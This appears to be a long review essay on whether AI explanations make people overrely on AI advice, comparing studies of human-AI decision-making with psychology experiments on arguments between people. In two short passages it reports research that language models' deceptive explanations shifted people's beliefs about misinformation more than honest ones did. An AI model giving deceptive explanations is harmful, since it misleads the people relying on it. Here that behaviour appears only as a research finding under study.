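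Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues that is better evidence that explanations persuade people. Deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. People saw an explanation in both cases, so the mere presence of one can't account for the difference.

### When more correct decisions come from more agreement

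Nidhi Mishra and colleagues tested explanations from a newer model in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was wrong on four of them. Some people saw only an overall recommendation, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details. Half of each group received written explanations.

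Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate assessments. The effect across both groups was statistically significant in the one-sided test that the researchers had planned. It came from the listings on which the AI was right:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
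|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, a gain of 4.7 points on right advice adds about 3.5 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of 2.3 points on wrong advice subtracts about 0.6. People mostly just agreed with the AI a little more often, and the net gain of 2.9 points requires no ability to tell good advice from bad. The increase in accepting wrong advice was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a modest change in either direction. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the explanations made overreliance worse, but there is no sign that they reduced it.

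The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation. When the two assessments agreed, displaying them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the assessments disagreed, displaying them made almost no difference to acceptance.

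This is close to what the heuristic account predicts, because an uninformative cue increased trust in both good and bad advice. But the display had the same form in both cases and increased acceptance only when people could see that the assessments agreed, so its mere presence does not explain the effect. Relying on agreement is also a reasonable habit, since two sources that agree are often more reliable than one. Here both assessments came from the same model, and participants received no feedback that could have taught them that agreement was uninformative.

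Other work suggests that people can use the content of an explanation when it contains a visible flaw. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an AI's explanation made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers in particular.

Mishra and colleagues also summarize two meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments. One, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the recommendations did not improve it further. The other covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. These averages confirm that explanations have not reliably produced the benefits researchers hoped for, but they are much less useful for explaining why. An average effect of zero on accuracy could mean that people ignored the explanations,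 or that explanations helped when the advice was right and did equal harm when it was wrong, as in two of the tasks that Bansal and colleagues studied.

### An exception on law-school questions

Explanations don't always raise agreement with wrong advice. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was wrong on four. They divided the participants into four groups of 20. One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one addition: an explanation from the language model, an expert explanation taken from the materials of Bansal and colleagues, or the AI's estimated probability for each option.

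| | Answer only | Language-model explanation | Expert explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Corrected wrong advice | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice. They scored 72.5% and were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. This is complementary performance if people working alone would also have scored below 72.5%. The experiment had no such group, but a lower score seems likely, since people who saw the AI's answer averaged only 48.5%.

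The mere presence of an explanation can't account for this pattern, since it would also have led people to accept more wrong advice. Persuasion can't account for it either, unless the model's arguments for its wrong answers were less convincing. Most likely, some people compared the argument with the question and found the mistake. An LSAT question contains everything needed for that comparison, whereas a student's record doesn't settle whether the student passed. Even so, participants failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

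The result needs replication. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong advice, and the difference between 47.5% and 27.5% is 16 decisions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for correction rates and for overall accuracy, so at least one is probably wrong.

It also does not fit well with the earlier LSAT experiment. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw expert explanations from the same set gave fewer correct answers than the comparison group in 2020, but slightly more in 2026. The comparison groups differed, because in 2020 even participants who received no explanation saw the AI's confidence. The AI may also have made different mistakes in the two experiments. Either way, the effect of the same explanations seems to depend on the situation in which people read them.

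Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, compared several kinds of support for the visual puzzles, with 20 people in each group. Participants who read language-model explanations corrected only 16.2% of the wrong AI answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The overall difference between groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and the recommendations in these two groups came from different AI systems, so the explanation group may have faced errors that were harder to spot. Still, a written description of a visual pattern is probably harder to compare with the puzzle than a verbal argument is with a passage of text.

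### When people can open the evidence

Most of these experiments recorded people's answers but not what they looked at before answering. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, came closer to observing this. They gave 208 crowd workers eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

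One group read an explanation of why the AI reached its verdict. Another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, for example because the two documents conflicted. The control group read text that only restated the verdict and the certainty score.

Participants in every condition named the evidence as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used it less often when they had a real explanation, and returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and rely less on the documents.

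So a written explanation can partly replace the evidence behind it. This offers another account of overreliance, in which a person reads a summary, finds it adequate, and doesn't open the document that would have contradicted it. This person has judged the explanation, not just reacted to its presence, but hasn't checked it independently.

The control text resembled a placebic explanation, so comparing the groups can isolate the effect of an explanation's content, which few of the other designs can do. The comparison can't isolate the effect of showing any explanation at all, because every group saw some text with the verdict.

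The choice participants faced also limits what the experiment can show about overreliance, because someone who asks for more research may have found an error or may simply be cautious. In a small pilot study, Warren and colleagues gave people unlimited time and asked them to judge the claims themselves. Those people often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. For the main experiment, the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim, partly to make participants engage with the AI's output. Some of the reliance found in experiments may therefore depend on how researchers frame the task and how much time they allow.

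### Making people think first

If people accept wrong advice because they don't think about it, making them think should help. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose, an approach known as cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted it to AI advice.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then replace it with something that tasted similar but contained few carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested four replacements. Its explanation gave each replacement's estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour.

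For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could have noticed the omission by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph. Each participant completed two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block.

Two of the designs showed the advice and explanation at once, one of them with a note about the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Three designs used cognitive forcing:

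- In the "update" design, people answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- In the "wait" design, a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- In the "on demand" design, people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the researchers pooled their data. The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were as follows.

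| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people were still right only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. For the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

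Overall accuracy did not improve either, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people accepted good advice, but the averages allow a rough estimate. When the AI was right, people seem to have chosen the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Because good advice was three times as common as bad advice, this small loss nearly cancelled a large gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong.

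The experiment is good evidence that people skip checks they could have made, or make them badly. Almost half of the people without AI found the right ingredient in the same photographs, so many of those who followed the AI could presumably have found it too. Nobody tracked where they looked, so it is unknown whether they never compared the list with the photograph or compared them carelessly.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about explanations. Every group that received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show that explanations caused any of the overreliance. The forcing designs may also have worked for different reasons. Answering first removes the AI's answer as an anchor, waiting gives people time to form a view, and a button lets them avoid the advice. Another possible reason, which the cost-benefit account relies on, is that the designs changed how much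 effort checking took.

This experiment gives mixed support for the common claim that people dislike cognitive forcing. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also rated their willingness to use them often at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the simpler designs, but that difference was not significant. Across all the designs, people tended to do worse on wrong advice the more they liked and trusted the system.

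The dislike was clearer among people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less, although they benefited from them most. Their overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among people with low scores, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. High scorers followed wrong advice more often in the first place, but low scorers made many more mistakes of their own (38% against 16% with immediate advice), and picking a different wrong ingredient doesn't count as overreliance.

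### Interventions timed to trust

Forcing everyone to think about every recommendation wastes effort when the advice is good. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried intervening only when people seemed likely to misjudge the AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

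When the doctors first disagreed with the AI, their trust predicted whether they would switch to its diagnosis. They switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. So even without explanations, the doctors were prone to both accepting wrong diagnoses and rejecting correct ones.

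The researchers then showed a supporting explanation only when trust was below 5, which reduced underreliance in those moments by 13–31% without an equal increase in overreliance. When trust was above 8, they instead showed reasons why the recommendation might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Final accuracy in the targeted moments rose in both cases.

Showing the same material all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. On the science questions, when the AI's stated confidence was accurate, these explanations made people with low trust in the AI reject more of its right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw too many misleading explanations and stopped believing them. If so, explanations may raise trust at first and lower it once people learn how often they are misleading.

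Two further interventions used no explanation. When trust was low, some participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the recommendation. The message implied careful reasoning but contained none, so it was a rough test of whether the mere appearance of competence increases reliance. It did not reduce underreliance. When trust was high, other participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before they could answer. This pause reduced overreliance even though it gave them no new information. At least some of the wrong answers that people accept must therefore come from haste, since there was no explanation to persuade or reassure them.

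Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and only some of their decisions were made during periods of high or low trust. Supporting explanations also came with a compulsory 15-second wait, so the delay may account for some of their benefit. The method would also be difficult to use in practice, because the system has to know how much a person trusts it. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead of asking them, their estimates were not accurate enough to identify when trust was too high or too low.

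## The critics' argument from human-to-human advice

If explanations make people overrely on AI because of how the human mind works, they should do the same when one person advises another. Vasconcelos and colleagues object that they don't. They make the point in a single sentence, which says that the bias theories can't account for research in which explanations improve performance "in human-human contexts". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

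1. If cognitive biases fully explain overreliance, people who receive an explanation will inevitably overrely.
2. These biases are part of human cognition in general, so they should operate whether the explanation comes from a machine or a person.
3. If people inevitably overrelied on one another's explanations, those explanations would not improve their decisions.
4. Explanations from other people do improve decisions.
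5. So overreliance is not inevitable, and biases are at best an incomplete explanation of it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues don't state steps 2 and 3, but their conclusion doesn't follow without them. Step 3 is wrong as it stands, because explanations can improve decisions just by increasing blind deference, as they can with AI advice. If a doctor is usually right, a patient who accepts any recommendation that comes with a reason will do better than one who ignores the doctor. The critics' argument needs evidence that explanations help people tell good human advice from bad.

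Step 1 also attributes more to the bias theories than most of their defenders claim. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that work on anchoring and on people's dislike of effort suggests that overreliance is "the default and inevitable state" of people who receive an explanation. But people can override a default, and Buçinca and colleagues, whom the paper cites on both points, found that overreliance falls when people have to think first. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves reach a milder conclusion, that overreliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice".

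### Automatic replies and voice assistants

Vasconcelos and colleagues also argue from everyday experience with machines. People rarely use an automatically suggested reply when writing an important email to their boss, and they override a voice assistant that has misunderstood a request.

This is a fair objection to any theory that people always anchor on a machine's suggestion or always avoid the effort of replacing it. But automatic replies and voice assistants don't usually come with explanations, so these examples don't show whether explanations raise trust.

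They are also unusually easy cases. Someone who asks for jazz and hears a weather forecast knows at once that the assistant has made a mistake, because they know what they wanted. A loan officer, however, doesn't know whether an applicant will repay. People may also reject an automatic reply because it sounds curt rather than because they have found an error in it.

Examples of the opposite behaviour are easy to find. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of health claims, some people read only that "the AI thinks that the statement is false/true". More than half of them moved their assessment towards the AI's. Getting a suggestion at all often had a bigger effect than the type of suggestion. So people sometimes dismiss AI advice easily and sometimes defer to it without any explanation. Both facts are difficult to account for with a theory that attributes deference entirely to explanations.

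### The five citations

For the claim about human explanations, Vasconcelos and colleagues cite five works, which they describe as research in cognitive psychology. To support the claim directly, a study would need to have people advise others, giving reasons to some recipients but not to the rest. It would also need to include some wrong advice and measure the accuracy of the final decisions. None of the five works does all of this, and only one comes close.

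In *Cicero*, a crowdsourcing experiment, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) had workers answer difficult questions alone, then paired those who disagreed to argue in a chat window. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. In another, they picked the word that best matched some clues and avoided others. Accuracy rose substantially after the discussions, more than when workers only read a written justification for the opposing answer.

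The design also addresses the problem of the trusting patient, at least on yes-or-no questions. When two people disagree on such a question, exactly one of them is right. If both were equally likely to give in, as many people would switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and average accuracy would stay the same. An increase in accuracy means the people with the wrong answer gave in more often, which may be because they understood the argument or because the person with the right answer sounded more confident.

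However, every group in the experiment received reasons of some kind, not just a partner's answer, and learning that someone disagrees can be enough to make people recheck their work. The workers were also unusually well prepared, since they had to pass a quiz on the rules of the task and the researchers trained them to tell good arguments from bad ones. The experiment is good evidence that people can correct each other by arguing, but it doesn't show how much an explanation adds to a piece of advice.

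Two of the other works are about machines. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations from a prototype music recommender, along with paper sheets that varied in how truthfully and fully they explained how the system had chosen the songs. After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had recommended it. The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, and the highest score was 8.4. They did not test whether anyone made better decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite the study again later in their paper, among studies of AI explanations.

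The result does count against the strong version of the heuristic account, though not for the reason the critics give. Some participants saw a drastically simplified explanation that named a single feature of each song. One complained that it kept going back to loudness, and the three lowest ratings of trust came from this group. This is only an indication, since each group had four or five people, but participants were evidently reading the sheets. Kulesza and colleagues also mention an earlier study of theirs in which a human instructor taught people how a recommender worked, and those who understood it better were better at controlling it. That study fits the argument better because one person was explaining something to another, although the instructor was teaching people about a system, not defending a recommendation.

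Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) is a field study of workplaces that were moving to computers, including three paper mills, a bank and an insurance company. According to a review at the time in The Christian Science Monitor, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, some mill operators had to depend on a machine they didn't trust, while others learned to rely on it completely. This is useful evidence about reliance on machines, but it is not about how one person's explanations affect another.

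Burton-Jones's essay *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* examines how researchers cite the book it discusses. It quotes another scholar's guess that most of them have "probably read about, rather than read all the way through" the book. Burton-Jones admits to seeing it cited often before finally reading it.

Bernard Barber's *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983) is a work of sociological theory. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) quotes two of its definitions of trust, neither of which is a finding about explanations. The first is an expectation of "technically competent role performance", and the second is an expectation that others will meet their moral duty to put one's interests before their own.

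If anything, the sociology of trust describes people who don't check. Lewis and Weigert (1985), who build partly on Barber's book, write in *Trust as a Social Reality* that trust begins when people no longer want further evidence or reasons for their confidence. Lee and See draw on Barber's and Zuboff's books, and Vasconcelos and colleagues cite Lee and See elsewhere, so the two books may have reached the list through the literature on trust.

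Only the last of the five works, Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), comes from cognitive psychology. It reviews research on explanation in an individual's own reasoning and expressly leaves out its role in communication. Much of the evidence concerns people who explain things to themselves. In one experiment, children, most of them three years old, worked through 24 problems, such as where a bear would look for an object that someone had moved while the bear slept. Children who had to explain every correct answer did better afterwards than children who had to explain only half of them. This suggests that explanations help the people who produce them, but someone who consults an AI is reading an explanation rather than producing one.

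Lombrozo does describe some experiments in which people received explanations. In one, participants learned about an invented species of ant. When they read that a feature of an ant had caused some property, they expected other ants with that feature to share the property, and almost stopped considering how similar the ants were overall. They took the explanation as given and reasoned from it, which is different from noticing that an explanation is bad. Lombrozo also warns that explanations based on false beliefs "can perpetuate inaccuracy", which a defender of the heuristic account could equally quote.

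These citations are weak, but the claim could still be true. One good case is enough to show that overreliance is not inevitable, and most people can supply one from school. A teacher points to the line where a minus sign went missing, and the pupil sees the mistake and corrects the answer. It is harder to establish how often this happens between adults making real decisions and what it depends on, and the five works contain very little about either question.

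### What the argument rules out

The strong version of the heuristic account is that an explanation raises trust whatever it contains. If the same psychology applies to human and machine advisers, a single case of someone trusting another person's advice less after finding the reasons for it poor would refute this claim. But the copying-machine experiment and the study by Nourani and colleagues already count against the strong version, so evidence from human advice adds little.

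The critics' argument has almost no force against the weak version, on which an explanation's presence raises trust when people lack the motive or the ability to check it. Defenders of that version can agree that explanations often improve decisions between people, and reply that those people were motivated and able to think. This was true of the workers in *Cicero*, who knew the rules, had a partner who could answer questions, and spent an average of nearly four minutes on each discussion. Workers who only read a written justification spent about 14 seconds on the task and improved less. The weak version would predict this, but a fixed text also can't respond to a reader's particular mistake, which may explain the difference just as well.

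The argument from human advice is also an odd one to use against the heuristic account, because the account's best-known evidence, the copying-machine experiment, was about reasons that one person gave another. In that experiment, the empty reason worked only for small favours. So a defender of the weak version should expect human explanations to help in some settings and mislead in others. Vasconcelos and colleagues allow for this when they discuss the limits of their work. They cite both the copying-machine experiment and the nutrition app, and write that it remains unclear whether explanations raise trust by improving understanding or by acting as a "blind signal".

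To support this defence, researchers would again have to decide in advance who lacks the motive or ability to check, then show that those people accept a *person's* wrong advice more often with an empty reason than with no reason. If people with little at stake were swayed by a computer's empty reasons but not a colleague's, there would be no general shortcut, and the defenders would need another difference between people and machines to explain the result.

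### Vigilance towards people and machines

Another defence is that people treat human and machine explanations differently. People have a lifetime of practice in judging one another, and perhaps they can't apply it to machines.

Psychologists call the capacity to screen what others tell us epistemic vigilance. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025) describes it as the ability to track the processes behind what people say, which lets us learn selectively from them. One part of it is motivational vigilance, which means tracking other people's intentions and incentives. For example, a car buyer discounts a dealer's reasons for buying the more expensive model, but takes the same reasons seriously from a friend who repairs cars.

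The idea gives the critics some support. If people routinely screen what they hear, an explanation should give them more to screen, and a bad one should count against the adviser. But people can be careful about whom they trust and still defer blindly to those they do trust. A buyer who has decided that the friend is honest and knows about cars may well accept the next recommendation without thinking about the reasons.

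Defenders of the heuristic account could argue that vigilance fails with machines. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) suggests that the processes that make conversational language models useful may also give them characteristics that bypass people's usual defences, even when the models are accurate and nobody intends to deceive. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. It would also explain only part of the evidence on overreliance, much of which comes from studies of highlighted words and simulated recommendations rather than fluent conversation.

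To support this defence, researchers would have to give people the same advice with the same reasons, vary only whether people believe it comes from a person or a machine, and find that people accept more wrong advice from the machine. They would also have to test the advice without reasons, because the gap between machine and human advisers should be larger when an explanation is present. If the gap were just as large without one, it would come from greater trust in machines rather than from the explanations.

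So far, there is little evidence for such a difference. Lee and See cite many studies in which people respond socially to technology and can react to computers much as they do to human collaborators. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. This counts against a large difference in how readily people follow the two, but moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so we can't tell from this result who overrelied.

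The deceptive explanations tested in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) changed people's beliefs, which raises doubts about how well people screen content. But a human liar might do equally well, so this result alone is not a reason to think that people are less vigilant towards machines.

The experiment by Bansal and colleagues complicates the critics' argument more directly, because human-written arguments misled people on law-school questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that even human-generated explanations seem to have increased reliance on incorrect advice. So an explanation doesn't protect people from error just because a human wrote it. If human advice does have an advantage, it must come from something else, such as who people think is speaking or the chance to ask questions.

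If a defender did show that only a machine's explanations set off the shortcut, neither dual-process theory nor the copying-machine experiment would be much evidence that the shortcut exists. The theory is about human thinking in general, and in the experiment a person gave the reasons.

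## When one person's reasons correct another's answer

An experiment can support the critics' argument only if it gives people reasons for both right and wrong answers, and more people accept the right ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues cited almost nothing of this kind, but psychologists who study reasoning in groups have run many such experiments. Their clearest results come from intellective tasks, which have an answer that can be shown to be correct using shared rules of language, logic or mathematics. Judgmental tasks, such as choosing the better of two paintings, have no such answer. Most real decisions fall between these two types.

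### Demonstrability and "truth wins"

The Wason selection task is an intellective task that most people fail. In a standard version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

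Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, describe an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998) in which 10–20% of people solved this task alone and 70–80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. Later studies found smaller but still large gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, report success rates of 9% alone and 50% in groups for Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, and 20% and 63% for a 2016 study. That study appears to be *The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust*, by Mercier, Deguchi and colleagues. They wanted to know whether the advantage depended on a Western approval of public debate, and found it in Japan too.

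Simple arithmetic shows how unusual these results are. Suppose 15% of people can solve a problem alone, and they meet in groups of five. If each group adopted the answer of a random member, 15% of groups would be right. If the majority decided, only about 3% would be, because at least three members would need to have solved it already. If one correct member could always persuade the rest, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins", the figure would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Moshman and Geil's groups did better still, which suggests that some found the answer together when no member had started with it.

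For truth to win, the person who has it must be able to show it to the others. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986) called this property demonstrability, and argued that it depends on four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a conceptual system, such as arithmetic, in which the problem can have a solution.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem understand the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
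4. The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The Wason task can meet all four conditions. A beginner who hears a chess grandmaster explain a subtle move may fail the third, because the beginner can't see why the move is right. *The more the merrier?* (2018) explains that on problems of low demonstrability, people who failed to find the solution may also fail to recognise it, so the group may never settle on it. Fok and Weld's view of AI explanations depends on a property much like demonstrability.

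A group could also reach the right answer without anyone evaluating an argument, because people who are right tend to be more confident and the others might just follow whoever sounds surest. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right chose that partner's answer, as did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong.

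### Arguments on paper

Trouche and colleagues therefore tested arguments separately from the people who made them. They gave 42 students in Paris three short arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

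After answering each problem, the student read a justification from someone who had attempted it earlier, and could then change their answer. Some justifications supported the correct answer and others the tempting wrong one. They were similar in length and contained no phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess". The justification for 10 cents sounded reasonable: the bat costs a dollar and the total is $1.10, so the ball must cost 10 cents. A reader could find the mistake by subtracting the ball's price from the bat's.

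Students who started with a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. None of the 35 right answers changed after an argument for the wrong one.

In the next experiment, 215 people recruited online answered a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The choices are "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined".

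The correct answer is "Yes", whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people choose "Cannot be determined" because the problem doesn't say whether Linda is married.

The researchers counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it, and 19 people met that standard. None of the 19 gave up the right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one. Of the 166 people who made the usual mistake, 65 switched to the right answer, "Yes", after reading an argument for it, and 62 of those could then justify it correctly.

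Follow-up experiments changed one feature at a time. In one, everyone read an argument for each side. In another, the researchers randomly chose five arguments for each side from those participants had written, in case the ones they had picked earlier happened to be unusually good.

| | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three arithmetic problems | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
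| Paul and Linda, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Paul and Linda, arguments for both sides | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| Paul and Linda, randomly chosen arguments | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

People's confidence was only weakly related to whether they changed their minds. In the larger Paul and Linda experiment, the most common confidence rating among people with the wrong answer was the top of the scale, "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about". The more confident half switched slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%), but the difference was not significant.

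Nobody abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, so relative self-reliance, a measure researchers use for AI advice, was 100%. The remaining mistakes were all underreliance. More than half of the people who were wrong read a sound argument, usually a sentence or two long, and rejected it.

However, the zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because anyone who had solved the Paul and Linda problem and could explain the solution was well protected against an argument that Linda's status was unknown. Overreliance on AI is mostly a worry when people don't already have a proof of the right answer. Trouche and colleagues' experiments include one good test of whether such people can resist a bad argument.

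### The same argument where it is invalid

The researchers then changed the question to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person. The correct answer was now "Cannot be determined", because Paul is looking at a married person if Linda is married, but nobody is looking at one if she isn't. Thirty new participants read the same arguments as before for "Yes" and "Cannot be determined", but the argument for "Yes" no longer worked.

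Only one of the 26 people who had started with "Cannot be determined" changed her mind (4%). With the original question, 21 of the 50 who had started with that answer switched to "Yes" (42%).

This comparison is a good test of whether the form of a reason is enough to persuade people. Both groups started with the same answer and read the same arguments, with the same names and logical-sounding structure. If people had been responding to being given a reason for "Yes", or to its wording, about as many should have switched in each group. The large difference means people were comparing the argument with the question. The 26 were also ordinary participants who had given the obvious answer, so most of them probably didn't have a proof to rely on.

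The result still has limits as evidence against the heuristic account. With only 26 people, the true rate of switching could be as high as 20%. Participants had already committed to an answer, which may reduce overreliance on its own, as it seems to with cognitive forcing. They also saw a valid argument for their own answer next to the invalid one, and the invalid argument made specific claims about Linda that a reader could test and reject.

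*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) came closer to testing the effect of an empty reason. Its 295 participants were given the original Paul and Linda problem, followed by either a complete argument for "Yes" or an incomplete one. One of the incomplete arguments read, in full, "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". Of those who first gave the usual wrong answer, 50% switched after a complete argument and 22% after an incomplete one.

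So an incomplete argument was less than half as persuasive, although it too had the form of a reason. It did contain a hint to consider both possibilities for Linda, which people seem to have used. Of the 26 who switched after an incomplete argument, 18 went on to write a complete one of their own.

Claidière and colleagues also separated the effect of arguments from the effect of knowing how other people answered. Some participants learned only that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had answered "Yes", the correct answer. None of those who had started with the usual wrong answer changed it. When participants also read an argument for each answer, 62% switched to "Yes". Even when they learned that 45 out of 50 had given the wrong answer, 47% switched to the right one if they saw the arguments. This helps address a gap in the earlier experiments, in which people might have changed their answers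 just because they learned that someone disagreed.

Authority had more effect. When the experimenters told people that "Yes" was the correct answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and 78% did when the experimenters also gave an argument. Of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone, only seven could give a complete argument for it. The other fifteen seem to have deferred without understanding why the answer was right, which was reasonable, since the experimenters presumably knew the answer. People can therefore evaluate a stranger's argument on its merits and still take an expert's word, so their ability to evaluate arguments doesn't protect them from an expert who is wrong.

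### What people learn from a discussion

A single good written argument persuaded about half of the people who had the wrong answer, and face-to-face discussion did better. Trouche and colleagues had 98 Swiss students solve the Paul and Linda problem alone, then discuss it in groups of three to five until they agreed. Of the 87 students in 22 groups who remained after exclusions, 22% had solved the problem alone, and 63% had the right answer after the discussion.

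All eleven groups with at least one member who had solved the problem reached the correct answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded companions who had all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found the answer although no member had started with it, and eight never found it.

The researchers excluded one group that didn't fit the pattern. One of its members had solved the problem, but the group decided that "married" and "not married" might not cover some people, such as widowers or those in civil unions. That point is defensible, but it meant the group no longer met the first of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, agreement on the conceptual system.

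The researchers then gave each student two new problems with a similar structure, to test whether the student had understood the answer or merely accepted it. One asked about dogs on different floors of a building, and its answer was "Yes". The other asked about buyers and sellers at a market, and its answer was "Cannot be determined", so students who had only learned to say "Yes" would get it wrong. Of the 87 students, 39% solved both.

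Trouche and colleagues write that most of the students convinced during the discussion transferred what they had learned, citing 31 successes among 55 students. But those 55 include the 19 who had already solved the original problem alone. Even if all 19 solved the new problems, so did 12 of the other 36. At least a third of the students who changed their minds had therefore learned something they could use again. Some of the rest may have gone along with their group without fully understanding why, while others may have understood the Linda problem but failed to solve the new ones.

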